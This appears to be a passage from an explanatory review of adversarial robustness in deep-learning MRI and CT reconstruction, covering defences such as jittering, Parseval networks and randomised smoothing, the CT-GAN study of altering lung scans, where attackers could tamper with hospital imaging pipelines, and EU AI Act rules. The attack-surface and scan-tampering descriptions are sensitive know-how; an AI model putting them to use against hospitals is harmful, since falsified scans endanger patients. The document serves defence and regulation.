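Krainovic and colleagues infer that training on real data already makes networks somewhat more robust, because real data usually contain slight noise. This should hold when the target image is cleaner than the measurements, but not when both contain the same noise, as in an inverse crime.

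### Limiting amplification directly

For small noise levels, jittering is nearly the same as ordinary training with an added penalty:

‖f(y) − x‖² + σ²‖J‖²

Here σ² is the variance of the added noise and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every measurement. ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J, which equals the sum of the squared amplifications over a complete set of perpendicular input directions.

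This helps explain why jittering can miss a weakness. With 16,384 measurements, an amplification of 1 in every direction is harmless but adds 16,384 to the sum. An amplification of 100 in a single direction adds only 10,000, so its penalty is smaller, even though an attacker needs only that one direction. Krainovic and colleagues also trained networks directly with this penalty to remove noise from grey-scale photographs. This worked well and smoothed the images less than jittering did, but required much more computation.

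A Parseval network is designed to limit how much it amplifies even the worst-case perturbation. The network's maximum amplification is at most the product of its layers' maximum amplifications, so if no layer enlarges a change to its input, neither does the whole network. Training encourages this by penalising the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix for each layer's weight matrix W, with a suitable rescaling for convolutional layers.

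Raj and colleagues attacked each network in their comparison and found the Parseval networks less robust than the adversarially trained ones. This is weak evidence about strictly bounded networks, because the researchers gave the penalty a weight of only 10⁻⁵, and a penalty doesn't guarantee that a network stays within the limit.

Limiting amplification to 1 would be too strict for MRI, because restoring a single bright pixel at acceleration 4 requires an amplification of 2. FIRENETs, the stable networks built from a sparse solver, allow more amplification, but they guarantee accuracy only for images that are close to sparse.

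### Smoothing an unrolled network

Randomised smoothing adds noise when the network is used, whether or not noise was also added during training. It runs the network on several copies of the input, each with different random noise, and averages the outputs. If the network responds sharply to a particular perturbation, the noise will disrupt that perturbation in most of the copies, so averaging reduces its effect.

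Smoothing can't help a linear method H because, as Krainovic and colleagues point out, the average of H(y + η) over zero-mean noise η is Hy, the same output as without smoothing. This matters for unrolled networks because their data-consistency steps are linear, and those steps were the sensitive part in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on multi-coil scans.

SMUG, the method of Liang and colleagues, applies smoothing only to the learned part and does so in every round:

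zₜ = average of D(xₜ + η) over the noise η
xₜ₊₁ = (AᴴA + λI)⁻¹(Aᴴy + λzₜ)

D is the trained denoiser, and the second line pulls the image back towards the measurements. Engineers first train D to remove Gaussian noise from full scans, then train the complete unrolled network with an extra loss that keeps D's output on a noisy intermediate image close to its output on the true image. A weighted version adds a small network that sets each noisy copy's weight in the average, generally giving better copies more weight.

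Liang and colleagues added these methods to several unrolled networks. For VarNet, they report the following averages over 64 test images:

| Version of VarNet | PSNR, clean | PSNR, random noise | PSNR, attacked | SSIM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.83 dB | 30.15 dB | 23.78 dB | 0.742 |
| Smoothed as a whole | 32.58 dB | 30.67 dB | 24.56 dB | 0.771 |
| SMUG | 32.64 dB | 31.24 dB | 27.85 dB | 0.821 |
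| Weighted SMUG | 32.78 dB | 31.43 dB | 28.26 dB | 0.831 |

Under attack, weighted SMUG scored about 4.5 dB higher than the ordinary network. On clean scans it scored 0.05 dB lower, which is well within the variation between images. The attack increased the ordinary network's mean squared error roughly eightfold and weighted SMUG's roughly threefold. Smoothing the whole network improved robustness much less.

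In other experiments with SMUG, increasing the smoothing noise made reconstruction more stable but eventually less accurate. As the noise increased, the difference between attacked and unattacked images kept shrinking, but the error relative to the true image first fell and then rose.

Liang and colleagues computed a new attack for each method, but they don't say whether they accounted for the smoothing noise. The software draws new noise on every run, so a gradient computed with one set of noisy copies may point in a slightly wrong direction for the next. An adaptive attacker should therefore average the gradient over many draws. If the researchers didn't do this, part of SMUG's advantage may come from a weaker attack. The attack in the main tests used only ten gradient steps.

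However, the perturbation budget was large. It allowed every k-space value to change by up to 2% of the largest value, which could exceed the actual signal far from the centre.

A theorem also bounds how much SMUG can amplify a perturbation, but the bound is too loose to explain these results, so the evidence for SMUG at practical noise levels is entirely experimental. For undersampled single-coil MRI, the bound grows without limit as the number of rounds increases unless the standard deviation of the smoothing noise exceeds about 0.8 times the largest ℓ2 norm that the denoiser's output can have. The norm of a 256 × 256 image is 256 times its root-mean-square brightness, so the noise would have to be about 200 times as strong as the image. With noise only as strong as the image, the bound on amplification is more than 10¹⁸ after eight rounds.

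Unlike adversarial training or jittering, smoothing takes extra time for every patient because the denoiser has to process each noisy copy in every round. Image quality stopped improving at about 10 to 12 copies. SMUG took about 25 seconds per scan, compared with nearly five minutes for a diffusion model that needed 150 steps.

### Cleaning the measurements first

Hospitals often can't retrain a network that a manufacturer has built into a scanner. Smoothing the whole network avoids this problem in principle, since it needs only the network's outputs. Another approach is purification, in which separate software P is designed to remove the perturbation before the data reach the network f, so the reconstructed image is f(P(y + δ)).

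A diffusion model can't be assumed to be a safe purifier just because it has learned what ordinary scans look like and was trained to remove noise. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024) found that such a model can itself produce an unstable reconstruction, with a noisy pattern that is hard to distinguish from the clean result. But diffusion models are not necessarily worse than other networks. In tests by Liang and colleagues, a diffusion model's PSNR under attack was only slightly lower than SMUG's.

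An adaptive attacker would optimise δ through P and f together. If P also uses random noise, the attacker would average over the noise, as with smoothing. A test that computes δ against f alone would show only that P disrupts perturbations made without knowledge of P.

If a perturbation matches the measurements of a realistic detail, any purifier that removes it will also remove that detail from the images of patients who have it. Purification can help only with other perturbations, such as the nearly invisible ones that Antun and colleagues used.

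### Ignoring noise without ignoring lesions

Adversarial training and jittering both teach a network that small changes in the measurements should not change the image. To preserve small lesions, the network has to learn the opposite for some of those changes. The two requirements are

f(Ax + δ) ≈ x, for noise δ
f(A(x + v)) ≈ x + v, for a lesion v

If the budget allows δ = Av, the network receives the same input in both cases and can't give both answers.

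Budgets in the literature are large enough for this to happen. The 256 × 256 scan used as an example earlier has an ℓ2 norm of 77. Most of that is near the centre of k-space, so the data have nearly the same norm. The largest relative budget that Morshuis and colleagues used, 2.5%, allows a perturbation with a norm of about 1.9. The 4 × 4 lesion has a norm of 1.2, and its signal in single-coil data can't have a larger norm than that. An attacker could therefore cancel the lesion's entire signal and still have budget left. Krainovic and colleagues trained MRI networks for budgets of up to about 17%.

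The two requirements are compatible only if the lesion's trace in the data is more than twice the perturbation budget. If half of this lesion's norm reaches the data, the budget has to stay below 0.3, or about 0.4% of the norm of the whole scan. Training with a larger budget pushes the network to fade the lesion or leave it out. Random noise of the same total size interferes less, because very little of it points along the lesion's trace. Jittering can therefore use stronger noise, although too much will still hide the lesion.

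The studies of these defences don't measure this side effect. Raj, Krainovic and Liang, each working with colleagues, all score error or similarity over whole images, and a missing lesion barely changes those scores. Jittering produces smoother images at large perturbation budgets, which is a warning sign. Another is that networks trained with more noise produced more false digits in the digit experiment by Iagaru and colleagues.

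Buğday and colleagues suggest that carefully constructed adversarial training may make hallucinations less common. It could plausibly reduce false details caused by sensitivity to noise, but it can't be expected to prevent those that a network adds because the scanner recorded too little data. Training against large perturbations could also make the network erase more real lesions.

Training with the synthetic features of Calivá and colleagues aims to make a network preserve small details, though it barely helped with real lesions. It doesn't train the network to resist noise, so it may leave sensitivity to noise unchanged or even increase it. Training a network to do both would require keeping the noise smaller than the change in the measurements caused by the smallest feature the network should preserve.

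### More varied training data

Besides erased lesions, scarce training data may explain adversarial perturbations in general, according to a theory cited by Calivá and colleagues. If so, training on more varied scans could reduce both problems without slowing reconstruction, but collecting raw measurements from patients with rare diseases is difficult.

Engineers can use attacks to help choose which examples to add to the training data. Calivá and colleagues mention a study that used attacks to add realistic variations in brightness to heart scans, which improved a segmentation network. Such variations resemble faults that real scanners produce, so they are probably more useful than arbitrary perturbations. Buğday and colleagues propose using their attack to generate training examples of false details. Those examples would have to look more like real disease than a white line does, or the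 network may learn only to avoid white lines.

Varying the sampling rate during training also matters. Liang and colleagues trained all their networks at acceleration 4 and tested them at accelerations from 2 to 8. Every method, including SMUG, did best at 4. Images were worse at 2, even though the scanner collects twice as much data as at 4, a failure that Antun and colleagues had found in older networks. SMUG did better than the other methods from 3 to 8, except at 4, but at 2 it was slightly worse than adversarial training, and the diffusion model held up better. Smoothing had reduced the networks' dependence on one sampling rate without removing it. Training at several rates would address that dependence more directly, because the training data would then include the extra measurements.

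## Who could attack an imaging system and what regulators require

Robust training can reduce accuracy, so whether it is worth using against deliberate attacks depends on how likely those attacks are. An attacker would need access to the hospital's data and a reason to choose an adversarial perturbation over simpler tampering.

### Motives

Finlayson and colleagues were mainly concerned with fraud against insurers that rely on software. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) lists more motives. A patient could add a small brain haemorrhage to his own scan and claim on a disability policy. A political opponent could make a candidate believe she has cancer, so that she withdraws from an election. A criminal could alter a few scans and demand payment to reveal which ones, and a murderer could hide a disease until it was too late to treat. These scenarios are hypothetical. The paper's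 introduction also mentions real attacks on hospitals, but those led to data breaches and interrupted services.

Almost all of these plans require a doctor to see the wrong anatomy. An invisible change to a finished scan would not do this, because the doctor would see the same image. An invisible change could succeed only where software makes the decision, as in Finlayson's insurance example, or where the attacker makes the change before reconstruction and the network turns it into something visible.

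### From the scanner to the diagnosis

The scanner stores its raw measurements, and a reconstruction computer turns them into an image. A workstation sends the image to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), from which radiologists and diagnostic software retrieve it. An attacker could interfere at any of these points, but a perturbation is useful at only a few of them.

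| Point of access | Plain alteration | What a perturbation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | Add or remove a lesion's signal | A smaller change to the data |
| Reconstruction computer | Replace the image or the software | Almost nothing |
| Archive, or the connection to it | Edit the finished image | Nothing against a radiologist |
| Input to diagnostic software | Edit the finished image | A wrong answer from an image that looks unaltered |

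To change the raw measurements, an attacker would need write access to the scanner's computers before reconstruction starts, and even hospitals may not have access to those data. A white-box attack would also have to find a suitable perturbation before the image was due.

Someone with that much access could add the signal a lesion would produce, without knowing anything about the network. For the small lesion in the earlier example, this change would fit within the usual limits on perturbation size. A perturbation tailored to one network could be even smaller, but it might have no effect if the hospital changed the software or reconstructed the data with a classical method.

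Any kind of change to the measurements gives an attacker one advantage over editing the finished image. The false image agrees with the stored raw data, so a hospital that reran the same reconstruction would get the same false result.

An attacker who controls the reconstruction computer can replace its output directly, so they have little reason to search for a perturbation. The same is true of an attacker who controls the archive and wants to deceive a radiologist.

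An invisible perturbation has an advantage over ordinary editing only when the target is diagnostic software, because it can change the software's output while a person who checks the scan sees nothing wrong. The doctor in the insurance example would already have the access required.

### CT-GAN and the radiologists

Mirsky and colleagues tested how well directly altering scans works on lung CT. They trained one generative network on cancerous nodules so that it could add tumours, and another on tissue with only tiny, benign nodules so that it could replace tumours with healthy-looking lung. Each network fills in a blanked-out cube of the scan with new tissue that blends into the surrounding anatomy.

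Three radiologists, with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience, then read 80 complete scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. The researchers had added cancer to 30 of them and removed it from another 30. The remaining 20 were genuine, and half of those were from patients with cancer. A screening network that had won a $1 million competition read the same scans.

| Reader | Added cancer, diagnosed as cancer | Removed cancer, judged clear | Real cancer, found | Healthy, judged clear |
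|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Radiologist 2 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Radiologist 3 | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Screening network | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The radiologists accepted 99% of the added cancers as real and missed 90% of the removed ones. (The paper's text gives 94% and 95.8% for removals, which don't match its table.) They made almost no mistakes on the genuine scans, so the alterations caused the errors. They agreed that a third of the patients with added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed some follow-up.

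Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer (9 of 15 readings) and 87% of those with removed cancer (13 of 15). With so few readings, these percentages are imprecise. Elsewhere the paper gives 70% and 90%, which is what you get by counting the screening network as a fourth reader that was wrong every time. The warning also made the radiologists suspicious of genuine scans.

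A cruder method, automatically pasting real nodules into healthy scans, worked much less well. When Mirsky and colleagues tried it on ten scans, one radiologist who knew to look for fakes identified all ten, though he also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Their own method's generated tumours still succeeded more than half the time against warned radiologists. This is a fairer comparison than the one they draw, which uses their method's near-perfect success against radiologists who had received no warning.

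None of the reconstruction attacks described earlier has been tested in a comparable reader study. There is therefore much better evidence that experts are deceived by edits to the finished scan than by perturbed measurements. Editing the scan also requires no knowledge of the reconstruction network.

### Protecting the images

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues also showed that they could intercept and alter a scan of a medical dummy on its way to the archive. The hospital had not effectively encrypted this traffic. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encrypting such traffic was not common practice. Hospitals may have improved since this test in 2019.

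Mirsky and colleagues recommend encryption and up-to-date software to keep attackers out, and digital signatures to detect changes to images. To sign an image, the scanner attaches a code to it, and the viewing software later checks whether the image still matches the code. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supports signatures, but the researchers had not seen a hospital archive use them.

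A signature proves only that nobody has changed the image since the scanner signed it. If an attacker has altered the measurements first, the scanner will sign the false image and the check will succeed. To prevent this, the scanner would have to sign the measurements as it records them and the reconstruction computer would have to check the signature, which only the manufacturer could arrange.

These defences do not replace robust training. Even in a hospital with perfect signatures, an unstable reconstruction network could turn ordinary noise into a false vessel, which is the kind of problem that concerned Antun and colleagues. Robust training would not protect the hospital from CT-GAN, even if it made the network perfectly stable.

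### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses both problems for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems should withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their makers should take measures against cyber-attacks, including adversarial examples. The legal text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" and requires measures against them "where appropriate".

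The word "designed" clearly covers a perturbation that an attacker computes, but not a noise pattern that happens to have the same effect. The noise pattern would presumably fall under the duty to withstand errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial and natural robustness. Many experiments in this field fall between the two, because researchers design the perturbation to learn what an accident could do.

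Article 15 doesn't prescribe a worst-case test, a perturbation budget or a limit on the resulting error. Technical standards and agreed ways of measuring robustness are supposed to supply these details. Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in Article 15 and wrote their analysis partly to inform those standards and measurement methods. Until the standards exist, a manufacturer has to decide which attacks to test and what counts as an adequate defence.

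### How the 2026 Omnibus changed the rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, delays the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. This is partly because the technical standards are late. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

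Medical devices nearly became exempt from most of these duties. The AI Act lists regulated products in two sections. Manufacturers of Section A products must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while the requirements reach manufacturers of Section B products mainly through the separate laws for each industry. The European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to Section B, and Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that they would then keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations. The device industry disagreed. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the trade association MedTech Europe, says the association had wanted a single route to compliance through the existing device regulations.

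Only machinery moved to Section B, so medical devices keep the high-risk duties for now. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, describes a separate Commission proposal to revise the device regulations, which would move medical devices to Section B too.

The Omnibus also leaves other ways a reconstruction network could avoid some or all of Article 15. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. It may then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those in Article 15, provided that the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

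If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Many of the reconstruction products now in hospitals could therefore remain outside Article 15 for years. It isn't clear whether retraining a network on new scans would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this deadline could apply to some older scanners if a public hospital counts as a public authority.

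### Whether reconstruction software is high-risk

According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, AI medical devices are automatically high-risk, except for a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves. A notified body, which is an independent organisation, must assess the rest. So reconstruction software sold as a medical device in its own right is high-risk if it needs this assessment.

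A network built into a scanner is harder to classify, because it may be only one component of the device. A component makes the system high-risk if it is a "safety component". The Omnibus excludes AI that has no bearing on safety and is used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency. A manufacturer might argue that this exclusion covers a network for shortening scans.

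The argument looks weak, because the next paragraph of the law still covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health. A reconstruction network that erases a metastasis could delay a patient's treatment. The argument would be stronger for software that only schedules appointments or chooses the most efficient order of scans.

Where the duties do apply, manufacturers won't need a separate approval, because the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official guidance, manufacturers can also combine the paperwork if they fully meet both sets of rules.

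### What FDA researchers recommend

Antun and colleagues offered their 2020 instability test to government agencies such as the FDA. Granstedt and colleagues, who work at the FDA, discuss research on worst-case perturbations but focus more on how well people or computer programs perform a medical task with the images. Their research paper does not set out FDA policy.

They recommend benchmark scans for which doctors know the patient's eventual diagnosis. They also recommend testing several tasks, such as detecting, measuring and classifying a lesion, because a network that improves performance on one task may worsen it on another. Such tests measure the harm to patients more directly than an attack does.

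### The case for requiring a worst-case test

One reason to include an attack on stored scans in the approval process is that it mostly uses computer time, while measuring how often failures happen takes many hours of radiologists' time. To show with 95% confidence that a false detail appears in fewer than one scan in 1,000, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 scans with no false details. Radiologists in the CT-GAN study took about ten minutes per scan. At that speed, one radiologist would need 500 hours to read 3,000 scans, and 5,000 hours to cover ten sampling settings. An attack can't replace this larger study, because it doesn't measure how often failures happen, but it can identify the networks and settings that most need one.

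The manufacturer is also well placed to run the test because it has the network's weights, which outside researchers usually lack, and so can use a white-box attack. Antun and colleagues argue that each network needs its own test because its weaknesses may be completely different from another's. A hospital can therefore learn little about the product in its scanner from results on published networks.

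### The case against

Antun and colleagues accept that instabilities should not rule out deep learning, since large statistical tests might show that the artefacts they cause are rare. If they are, a mandatory test for instabilities could keep a useful product off the market because of an error patients would almost never encounter. VarNet appeared slightly more sensitive to attacks than the other methods, but it reconstructed small abnormalities best.

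A pass mark could also make products worse. Under a strict limit on amplification, the crude zero-filled image would pass, and manufacturers could meet the limit by smoothing away small lesions. A looser limit would reduce this problem, but no single limit suits every scanner and sampling pattern.

Passing an attack test does not prove that a network is stable, and a manufacturer that runs its own test has a reason not to search too hard for failures. Notified bodies could run the attack instead, but they would need the network's weights, as well as staff who know how to adapt an attack to each design.

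Finally, classical methods can also fail under attack, so a rule that applied only to neural networks would be hard to justify.

### A more limited requirement

Most of these objections apply to a pass mark, not to the test itself. A regulator could instead require manufacturers to test the new network and the method it replaces with the same perturbation sizes and an equally thorough search, and to report both results. The report would also have to show whether each method preserves small lesions, so that a method could not appear stable just because it smooths them away. If the new network failed under much smaller perturbations than the old method, the regulator could ask for a larger study with random noise and real patients.

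Regulators could immediately set a pass mark for one part of the 2020 test, which checks whether the image gets worse when the scanner collects more data. This check requires no attack or perturbation budget, and a manufacturer can't pass it by making a network less sensitive to small lesions. Several networks have failed it, including some trained for robustness. A manufacturer whose network failed could retrain it at several sampling rates or restrict the scanner to the settings at which the network works.
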